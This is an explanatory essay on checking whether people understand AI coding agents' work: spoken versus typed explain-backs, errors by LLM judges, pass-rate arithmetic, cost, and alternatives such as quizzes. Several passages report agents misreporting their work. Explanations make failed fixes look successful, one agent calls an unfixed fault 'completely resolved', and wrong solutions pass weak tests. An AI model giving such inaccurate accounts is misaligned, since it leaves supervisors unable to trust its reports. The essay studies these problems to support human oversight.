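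#### Accents and second languages

An international student in New York wrote that the hard part was sometimes putting ideas into English under pressure, rather than knowing the subject. If a supervisor pauses, the judge can't tell from the pause whether she is looking for an English word or doesn't know what the program does. Typing would give her more time to find the word, and she wouldn't need it if she could explain the work in her own language to a judge who speaks it. Speaking may also make people who stutter or take longer to form an answer seem to understand less than they do.

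Before the New York examination, several students worried that the agent wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, they seemed to have had more trouble putting their thoughts into words than with their accents. But the researchers didn't measure transcription errors, so they can't say whether these were more common for some accents. In spring, the researchers displayed a live transcript, which let students notice and correct mistakes. They recommend a text-based alternative for people who can't use the voice format, but hadn't built one yet.

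Telling a judge to ignore hesitation may not stop it from affecting the grade. The grading models had instructions to disregard it, yet in one published example a model lowered a student's communication score to 2 out of 4, partly for "severe disfluency and rambling". Fluency is arguably a fair part of a communication grade, but it shouldn't count in an explain-back, which should measure whether the supervisor understands the work.

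### How to test speech against typing

Neither university had some students speak and others type, and their examinations differed in many other ways, including subject, length and questions. In the spreadsheet experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, participants explained an agent's work aloud, but the researchers were comparing two agents, not speech with typing. These studies therefore can't show whether a judge would find more gaps in a supervisor's understanding if she spoke instead of typing.

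A better experiment would randomly assign supervisors to speak or type about the same piece of an agent's work. Everyone would close the summary before explaining, and have the same time limit and the same opportunity for follow-up questions. They would then take a performance test, such as finding a fault in the work. Speech would have an advantage if judges accepted fewer spoken than typed explanations from people who later failed the test, without rejecting more spoken explanations from people who passed.

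The researchers could also check whether hesitation helps judges predict the test results. Some judges would hear recordings of the spoken answers, and others would read accurate transcripts of them with the pauses and "um"s removed. If the listeners predicted no better than the readers, a team could let its supervisors type their answers without losing anything.

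## When does the check give the wrong answer?

The judge can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a supervisor's explanation, whether it is spoken or typed. A false pass leaves the supervisor responsible for work they don't understand. A false fail wastes time and might take the work away from the person best able to look after it.

### Passing without understanding

The easiest way to pass without understanding the work is to restate the agent's summary. If the head of the shop's software team writes "it remembers recent payments so that nobody pays twice", she has changed most of the agent's words but added nothing. The Explanation Gate rejected many answers like this, but a better summary makes them harder to catch. If the agent has also explained why the program keeps its own list, she can restate that reason too, and her answer will look complete. The judge then has to ask about something the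 summary doesn't cover, because people can often state a rule they can't apply, like the patients who could read out a dose but couldn't count the pills.

She could also paste the changed files into a second AI, which may give her an accurate account that goes well beyond the summary. That's a sensible way to study the change beforehand, but if she just reads the account out, the judge will find that it matches the code and pass her. She may have the same AI available when payments stop at midnight, but she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

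Someone can pass the check without understanding the change by giving a fluent but general answer. "Payment systems have to handle repeated requests, so it's good practice to check for an earlier charge first" is true of almost any online shop, and someone who had never seen the change could say it. A judge can guard against this by considering whether the answer would fit a different program equally well.

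The judge can also cause a false pass by helping too much. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes chat-based exams in which a language model asked students follow-up questions and updated its grade after every answer. The researchers later had a model from another company regrade 40 of the conversations, reading each from beginning to end. The original grader had given the top grade too easily, apparently because it gave students too much credit for things they said only after detailed follow-ups. When the original model regraded the whole conversations, its new grades differed from its earlier ones in the same way, so the problem was grading turn by turn rather than the model. A judge should therefore wait until the explain-back is over before grading it, and then consider how much of the answer came from her own questions.

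### A faithful account of a false summary

The most serious false pass happens when the supervisor perfectly understands a summary that is wrong. This nearly happened with the sales manager's first answer. If a judge has read only the summary, even her follow-up questions will be based on the same false account.

Pan, Kang and colleagues built *ExplainBench* (2026) to measure how accurately coding agents describe their own changes. They took 297 faults from real open-source programs, the fixes five agents submitted for them, and the explanation each agent gave when it finished. They showed each explanation, without the fix, to another model, GPT-5-mini, and asked it four kinds of multiple-choice question.

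| | About the whole program | About one function |
|---|---|---|
| What the fix should do | Which condition should hold once the fault is gone? | Which expression best describes the change the developers intended? |
| What the fix really does | Does a test that exposes the fault pass or fail, before and after the fix? | Which value is different after the fix? |

The correct answers in the first row came from the developers' own fix, and those in the second row came from running the agent's fix. The model could always answer that the explanation didn't contain enough information. An agent's score was how often the model answered correctly from its explanations, averaged over the four kinds of question. The researchers chose a fairly weak model because a stronger one might have worked out the answers without the explanation.

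The agent that fixed the most faults ranked fourth out of five for its explanations, and the agent with the best explanations ranked fourth for its fixes. So a team can't assume that an agent that writes good code will describe it accurately. More seriously, in 79.3% of the cases where a fix had failed, the model judged from the explanation that it had worked.

That figure covers only failed fixes, so it doesn't mean that four out of five explanations are false. If one fix in five failed, about 16 of every 100 explanations would make a failed fix look successful:

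0.20 × 0.793 ≈ 0.16

The reader was also a model. An engineer might be more suspicious, although the model's answers agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 40 questions (Cohen's kappa was 0.7). The agents were among the best on a public leaderboard in February 2026, and newer ones may be more accurate. But a review by Qiao and colleagues of 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 had already found that AI explanations of code were often inaccurate or unclear.

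One of the failed fixes shows how hard a false summary can be to catch. A program was supposed to report an error if a list of folders included the application's own default folder, but it missed the folder when the list stored it in a different format. The agent rewrote a neighbouring check for repeated folders, which did not fix the fault, but it reported that all 59 tests had passed and that the problem was "completely resolved". A supervisor could study the new code and explain how it detects repeated folders. A judge who compared her explanation with the code would find it accurate, but both of them would still believe that the agent had fixed the fault unless they ran the program.

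Pan and colleagues built a second agent that writes tests, runs them before and after the fix, and corrects the explanation if the results contradict it. In this case it added a warning that the program would still miss the default folder. The second agent cost about $0.05 per explanation and raised the agents' scores by 10.9% on average. A judge could ask for test results like these before the explain-back begins.

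A false summary from the agent can also cause someone who understood the work to fail the check. Suppose the sales manager had checked the deleted records himself and said, "It removed 45 duplicates and 15 people who share an office address." A judge who trusted the summary would have marked him wrong, because the agent had reported 60 duplicates.

### Skill that people can't put into words

Some people can do things they can't explain, and a judge who only listens to explanations will fail them. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied this in three experiments with simulated systems. The best-known system is a sugar factory, in which people choose how many workers to employ each round and try to keep production at 9,000 tons. They don't know the rule that determines production, which Buchner, Funke and Berry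 (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give as:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

The factory's output is twice the number of workers minus its previous output, with workers counted in hundreds, output in thousands of tons, and both kept between 1 and 12. If the factory has just produced 5,000 tons, 800 workers will produce 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If it has just produced 9,000 tons, the same 800 workers will produce only 7,000. In about two thirds of rounds, the output is 1,000 tons higher or lower than the rule gives.

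With practice, people became significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control. An explain-back would have missed what the first group had learned, and it might have passed people in the second group who still couldn't control the systems. Instruction improved control when people also talked aloud while they worked, but talking aloud had no effect without instruction.

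Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer slightly fewer questions correctly. Later researchers have questioned what these results show. Buchner and colleagues, who included Berry, suggested that people who were good at the task did worse on the questions because they kept production near 9,000 tons and rarely saw what happened at other levels, which the questions also covered.

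To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds. In the second block, students who met a wider variety of situations reached the target less often (r = −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (r = 0.37). Students got 56% of questions right when they had met the situation before and 39% when they hadn't. So skilled people may do badly on questions because they have never had to deal with the situations being asked about. In a second experiment, however, a group whose target changed from block to block met more situations than a group whose target stayed the same, but answered fewer questions correctly.

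The researchers also simulated players who employed 900 workers every round. These players reached the target in 10.3 of 30 rounds on average, while the students reached it in about 9 rounds of their second block. Someone could do as well as a typical student without knowing anything about the rule, so a performance test can produce false passes too.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a critical review, argues that researchers have exaggerated the role of unconscious influences because they tested people's awareness poorly. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) write that a clear laboratory case of someone acquiring a specific piece of knowledge that they can't report "has been elusive". But Sanchez, Gobel and Reber (2010), in *Performing the unexplainable*, reported that people reliably learned a sequence of movements without explicit knowledge of it. In later experiments, Berry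 and Broadbent found that a crucial factor was how noticeable the relationship was between people's decisions and their actions.

False fails of this kind should be uncommon when a supervisor has only just received an agent's work. Skill that people can't describe usually comes from practice, and she hasn't practiced with the new code. If she has read one paragraph about the payment step and says she understands it but can't explain it, she probably doesn't understand it. The same claim is much more plausible from an engineer who has kept the shop's payments running for five years, and the judge could ask him to demonstrate what he knows. The judge should also ask him about the kinds of failure he deals with, because he may know little about the others.

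### Mistakes by the judge

If the agent that cleaned the customer list also judges the manager's explanation, it may repeat its mistake when judging. It assumed that two records with the same email address belong to the same customer, so it would accept his wrong answer and reject the right one. A new conversation with the same model might not help, because the model could easily make the same assumption again.

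Models can also favour writing in their own style, which is why Sankaranarayanan used a different model as the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the model. A supervisor who borrows the agent's phrases might therefore score higher when the agent's own model is the judge, although nobody seems to have tested this with explain-backs.

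#### Are models too lenient?

Whether the check is wrong seems to depend on the task and on what the model has to compare the answer with. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models rate how relevant documents were to a search, and the models' ratings were too high much more often than too low. In *MAGIC* (2025), a model's essay scores stayed close to the average and showed some grade inflation, while people used the full range.

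In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model that judged another model's legal answers was too strict. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong (0.9 ÷ 28.0) but rejected 15% of those they considered right (10.8 ÷ 72.0). It sometimes rejected correct answers that lacked detail. In an explain-back, a judge like this would often fail supervisors who understand the work but give short answers.

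Telling a model to grade more strictly or leniently is a risky way to correct its marking. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), strict instructions made several models' exam marks much less accurate than neutral instructions did, mostly by making the marks too low.

An average can also hide mistakes. In *BenGER* (2026), which tested models on German law problems, the model judge's average score was almost identical to the human reviewers' average. But the reviewers' scores for the same solution typically spanned 23.9 points, so matching their average was weak evidence that the judge had scored any one solution correctly. The judge was also less reliable when a model had written the solution. Its scores for whether the result was correct correlated with the human scores at 0.76 for solutions written by people, but at 0.62 for those written by models. So if a supervisor has an AI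 write her explanation, a model judge may be less reliable at judging whether it's right.

#### What to give the judge

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that giving a judge a marking scheme matters more than how capable the judge is. With a scheme for each exam, small, cheap models gave the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the scheme, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer included in the scheme. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, also found that a task-specific marking scheme did the most to bring automatic graders into line with human ones, though it warns that researchers have often done only limited testing of such graders.

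An explain-back has no ready-made answer key, so someone has to write one from the work itself, such as the customer list, the deleted records and the results of any tests. If they mark explanations against the agent's summary instead, every mistake in the summary becomes a mistake in the marking.

A different model is most useful for writing the official answer, because the agent that did the work can put its own mistake there. The exam study found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family once they had a marking scheme, but its official answers didn't come from the models it was grading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, used both precautions. Neither of its two judges was among the models taking the exam, and the main one marked against a verified answer and a worked solution.

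People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the two researchers each graded the same ten conversations without seeing the models' grades. One was more lenient than both models that had graded the whole conversations, while the other was stricter and closer to those models. Because people can disagree with each other as well as with the model, it helps to have at least two people check the sample.

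The sample has to include passes, because supervisors may complain about a false fail but are unlikely to report a false pass. It also needs to be fairly large. Suppose 14% of a judge's passes are wrong. The chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample of 20 is still about 5%:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even 20 correct passes in a row wouldn't rule out a 10% error rate. The people checking should also look at the work, or the summary could mislead them the same way it misled the judge.

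### How far to trust a pass

Even a fairly good check can produce many false passes. If 40 of 100 supervisors understand the work they are responsible for, a check that passes 90% of those who understand it and 30% of those who don't will pass 54 people, 18 of whom don't understand the work.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Don't understand | 18 | 42 | 60 |
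| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Of the 54 people who pass, 36 (67%) understand the work. Of the 46 who fail, 42 (91%) don't understand it. So a fail is good evidence that someone doesn't understand the work. But a third of the people who pass don't understand it either, even though the check passes 90% of those who do, because the people who don't understand outnumber those who do and 30% of them pass.

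For any other group, the share of passes that are correct is:

(*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here, *p* is the share of supervisors who understand the work, *s* is the share of those supervisors who pass the check, and *f* is the share of the others who pass. The next table uses different values for these rates.

| Supervisors who understand | Of these, pass | Of the others, pass | Passes that are correct | Fails that are correct |
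|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 30% | 67% | 91% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% | 97% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 92% | 64% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 86% | 93% |
| 40% | 70% | 10% | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows apply the same check to different groups of supervisors. If only 20% of supervisors understand the work, most of those who pass don't understand it. This is a problem because a team will probably care most about the check after a large, complicated change, when the fewest people are likely to understand. If 80% understand, a pass is very reliable, but more than a third of those who fail do understand the work.

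With a stricter judge (last row), far fewer people pass without understanding than in the first row, but 12 of the 40 who understand fail, up from 4.

When a judge is strict and most answers are right, its rejections are less reliable than its acceptances, as with the legal answers in *Beyond Case Law*. By the human raters' standard, 98.6% of the answers the judge accepted were right, but only 71.5% of those it rejected were wrong. These rates describe whether a written answer was correct, so a team can't use them to estimate how many supervisors understand their work. Nobody seems to have measured such rates for explain-backs. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, 10 of the 26 people who passed his gate couldn't repair their program afterwards, but this is only a rough hint of what the rates might be.

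A second check would help if its mistakes had nothing to do with those of the first. Of the 54 supervisors who passed, 36 understand the work and 18 don't. About 32 of the 36 would pass again, but only about 5 of the 18, so about 86% of those who passed twice would understand the work. But someone who passed the first time by talking well about payment systems in general will probably pass again if the second judge asks the same sort of question. The second check is more useful if it asks for something different, such as a prediction of what the program will do with a particular order, which the judge can test by running it.

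## When is an explain-back worth the time, and what could replace it?

A second check makes a pass more reliable, but even one check per change could take up much of a supervisor's day. Suppose the head of the shop's software team approves 20 agent changes a day and spends five minutes explaining each one back. That takes 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Developers at large organisations spend only 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing each other's code (Monperrus, *The End of Code Review*, 2026). If a colleague judges the explanations, he needs another 100 minutes to listen, plus time to study each change beforehand. Each check in the Explanation Gate took about two minutes, but a model judged the explanations and the pieces of code were short.

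For any one kind of change, explain-backs save time if:

chance of preventing a problem × time the problem would cost > time the explain-back takes

If an explain-back takes five minutes and one in 50 prevents a problem, preventing one problem takes about four hours of explain-backs. That saves time only if the problem would have taken longer than that to fix. A button in the wrong colour takes ten minutes to fix, while charging several hundred customers twice could mean days of refunds and apologies. Nobody has measured how often explain-backs prevent problems, so one in 50 is a guess. But unless the true figure is much higher, most small changes aren't worth checking this way.

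### Which changes to check

An explain-back is most useful for changes that are hard to reverse. The shop can easily restore a confirmation email that the agent reworded, but it may never recover old customer records that the agent deleted. An explain-back is also worthwhile when other people will build on the work, as with the list of recent charges that a reorder button would have to use. The supervisor should also be able to explain anything she will have to repair at midnight or defend to a customer's bank.

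The amount of work an agent did is a poor guide to whether an explain-back is worth the time. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* points out that someone can delegate heavily and still understand the result, while one critical component that nobody understands can create a lot of cognitive debt. Developers already consider how much code matters when they decide how good it has to be. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who called some agent-written simulation code "pretty gross" but didn't mind, because it worked and wasn't part of the released program.

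Many teams also give risky changes extra attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and half of the 203 respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes. After two serious outages in March 2026, Amazon introduced a 90-day requirement for two-person review and formal approval of changes to about 335 critical systems, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. An internal document mentioned AI-assisted changes among the causes of recent incidents, but Amazon publicly blamed misconfigured access controls. A team that already keeps a list of critical systems could use it to decide when to ask for an explain-back.

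Any such list works only if someone recognises the risky changes. If the agent describes a change to the customer database as "minor cleanup", the supervisor may never select it. So it makes sense to also pick one or two of the remaining changes at random. Three important changes and one random one would take her 20 minutes a day instead of 100.

### Understanding the work or finishing it

Explaining work back takes only a few minutes if the supervisor already understands it, but reaching that understanding can take much longer. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues found this when they watched 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company use an AI agent (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026). The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring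 test.

The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent built it from the same information the model then used to make predictions. The model therefore seemed right at least 90% of the time, but only because it was predicting something it had been given. Of the 15 people who ended up with a model, 11 had one with this fault, and none of the 11 noticed.

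Ma and colleagues scored how complete each person's work was and asked them five questions about it, such as what the model used to make its predictions. They also classified the sessions by how people had worked and what they got out of it. The seven sessions that ended in understanding produced work that was 23% complete on average, compared with 74% for the 12 that ended in completion. (One person refused to build anything.) Two designers finished everything but couldn't answer any of the questions correctly.

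The trade-off may be less severe than these figures suggest. The researchers didn't count questions about stages a person hadn't reached, so people who built less had less to explain. The time limit was also very tight, since the company had given job applicants several days, though without AI. Nobody had to do an explain-back during the task, so the study didn't measure how long one would take. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

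The study also suggests that a novice may not learn much from one task. One designer spent the session asking the agent good questions, such as how to treat employees who haven't left yet but still might. He built almost nothing and afterwards couldn't recall the specifics of what he had asked about. A few follow-up questions probably won't be enough for a supervisor this new to a subject. It may be better to have someone else take responsibility for the work, or to set aside days rather than minutes for learning.

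### Do experts need the check?

People with more experience in data science scored 51% on the questions about their work, compared with 22% for the others. The experienced people more often broke the task into parts, examined the data themselves and told the agent which method to use. An expert who works like this has had to think about how the work fits together and why, so she may learn little from an explain-back.

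But three of the eight experts scored zero. They had left nearly everything to the agent, and one of them handed the task to three more agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. So the judge should consider how the supervisor worked on this change as well as how experienced she is.

Asking the supervisor how involved she is may not give an accurate answer. Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked people how involved they usually stay when they work with AI. During the session, seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference, but a record of what the supervisor asked and changed would be better evidence than her own description.

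### Quizzes, predictions and other alternatives

A supervisor could also check or improve her understanding in other ways. The times in this table are rough guesses for a change like the payment fix.

| Alternative | What it can reveal | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz written by the agent | Whether she knows what the agent thought to ask | 5 min | Mostly practitioners' reports |
| Predicting the result of a new input | Whether she knows how the program behaves | 2 min | Experiments, without a clear gain |
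| Making a small change by hand | Whether she can use what she knows | 15–30 min | Indirect support from experiments |
| Stepping through the work | Where the program does something she didn't expect | 10–20 min | Practitioners' reports and mixed experiments |
| Exploring an interactive model | Whether she knows how the parts affect each other | 10 min, plus building it | Practitioners' reports and one small experiment |

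#### Quizzes

Litt has an agent write an explanation of each change with a five-question quiz at the end, and he won't send code to others until he can pass. He follows the same rule when he reviews other people's code. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because an agent can work faster than he can understand. Other programmers ask an agent for five increasingly difficult questions about the whole program, then discuss their wrong answers with it. A quiz takes up much less of people's time than an explain-back because no colleague has to take part.

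Models can write accurate questions, at least simple ones. *VibeJam* (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 27 questions about websites people had built with agents, and the researchers found no factual errors in them. People averaged 76%, where guessing would have given 50%. But the questions covered only which features and functions a website contained, which someone could know without knowing how any of it works. A quiz can also repeat the agent's mistakes. The sales manager's agent might have asked how many duplicates it removed and marked "60" as correct.

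#### Predictions

A prediction is easy to mark. The judge might ask what the shop's program does when a customer places the same order twice in an afternoon but has the second sent to a different address. Running the program then shows whether the supervisor was right. Balepur and colleagues similarly asked their students what would happen to their game if its code changed.

It's less clear that predicting helps people learn. In the first experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who predicted values as the AI's code ran averaged 54.1% on later tasks without AI. They scored higher than students who just received the code, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.123). One student also complained of not being told why the code was designed that way. Similarly, a supervisor could predict everything the payment step does without knowing why it keeps its own list.

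#### Changing something by hand

The supervisor could write a small change herself, such as letting customers confirm that they want a second identical order. She would need to find the right place in the code and avoid breaking the protection against double clicks. This is a performance test, so it gives better evidence of understanding than an explanation does, but it takes the longest.

Experiments only indirectly support asking people to make a small change to an agent's work. Oertel and colleagues found that people spot errors somewhat better in code they wrote themselves, but nobody in that study made such a change. The benefit probably depends on having to decide what to write. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues had students retype the AI's code line by line, each task took 17 minutes instead of 10, with no significant gain, and one student called it "extremely annoying". Claude Code's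 Learning style leaves small pieces for the user to write, but Michels and colleagues say nobody has evaluated whether it closes the gap in understanding.

#### Stepping through and interactive models

Litt once had an agent write a program to move his website to a new framework, and he couldn't tell whether it was right. He then asked for a tool that let him carry out the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He says this gave him an understanding similar to what he would have gained by doing it by hand, but much faster.

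Experiments on working in steps have had less encouraging results. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first study, students did best when they had to say what each step should do before seeing the code. In the second, students who did this scored 55.0%, slightly below those who just received the code, and took 14 minutes instead of 8. But their confidence matched their later scores a little better.

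An interactive model lets someone change one thing and see what happens to the rest. Litt learned how a video game drew its garden in perspective by dragging rocks around and watching their coordinates change. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 16 developers, who each made three changes to a project with a coding agent. Half also had a live diagram of the project's parts, which they could edit to instruct the agent. Both groups scored about the same on the main comprehension test, but those with the diagram showed a better grasp of how the parts were related. Those with the diagram also found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less.

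These tools are useful only if they are correct. If the agent wrongly believes that the payment step it wrote can safely handle two simultaneous requests, the model it builds of that step may show them being handled safely.

Stepping through the work and exploring a model are ways for a supervisor to learn, but neither lets a judge tell whether she understood. She might use one of them to study an important change and then explain the change back. For routine changes, a single prediction may be enough.

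### Does the supervisor have to understand at all?

All of these methods assume that someone needs to understand the work. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that people no longer need to inspect most code changes. He says reviewers tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes the tests, so their approval gives little assurance. He also says they can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers said the same of line-by-line review.

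He would have independent agents review the code instead, preferably several based on different models. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. People working within a time budget would probably be similarly selective.

Some developers already work this way. Michels and colleagues describe Peter Steinberger, who reported running about a hundred agents on one program without stopping to read the code. He later joined OpenAI, which makes the agents. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer whose team gives bugs back to the AI when the developers can't understand the code, then runs tests to check that everything still works. According to the study, this works around the team's lack of understanding without fixing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. If agents keep getting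 better at repairs, though, the team may never need to understand the code.

Monperrus presents no new data, and his case is strongest where tests can show whether the work is right. Even there, tests can miss a lot. Michels and colleagues cite an audit of 30 leading coding agents in which about one in five "solved" problems had a wrong solution that passed weak tests. Newer agents may do better, but they can't test for a requirement that nobody has told them about. The shop's tests might all pass while the program refuses a customer who really wants a second gift, because no test will check for this until someone decides it is a mistake.

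His argument about shared knowledge is less convincing. He cites research which found that code review catches few deep faults and is mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. He suggests that agents could spread the knowledge by writing explanations. But the experiments on reading and understanding give good reason to doubt that having an explanation would be enough for people to understand the work.

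Litt, on the other side, argues that people need to understand the work to participate in it. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, makes a more practical argument. According to Michels and colleagues, he credits AI tools with finding more than a hundred issues that curl has since fixed, but says the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl in May 2026, it reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one after review.

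People may also want to understand work because they have to answer for it. One designer in Ma and colleagues' study said he wouldn't leave a vague task to a single AI request if he had to present the result to the company's leaders and be responsible for it. He would still be responsible even if an agent had approved the result. He could present it without understanding it, but he would have trouble answering unexpected questions.

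Both sides could be right about different work. If the shop needs a script to rename some photographs, someone can check the photographs afterwards and delete the script. But if the shop needs a payment step that will last for years, at least one person on the team has to understand it well enough to decide how it should change and explain to customers why it refused their orders. A fair test would follow teams for several months. Some would rely on agents' reviews, and others would add explain-backs for important changes. The test would compare the teams' faults, repair times and handling of new requests.

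Some open-source projects already require a person to take responsibility for AI-assisted work. Michels and colleagues report that the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label such work "Assisted-by" and forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to put their own names to a change. The Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions. Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's definition, under which code isn't vibe-coded if someone has reviewed, tested and understood it, even if a model wrote every line. Under that definition, a maintainer enforcing the ban would need to know whether the contributor understood the code. An explain-back might help the maintainer judge this, since it can't be determined from the code itself.
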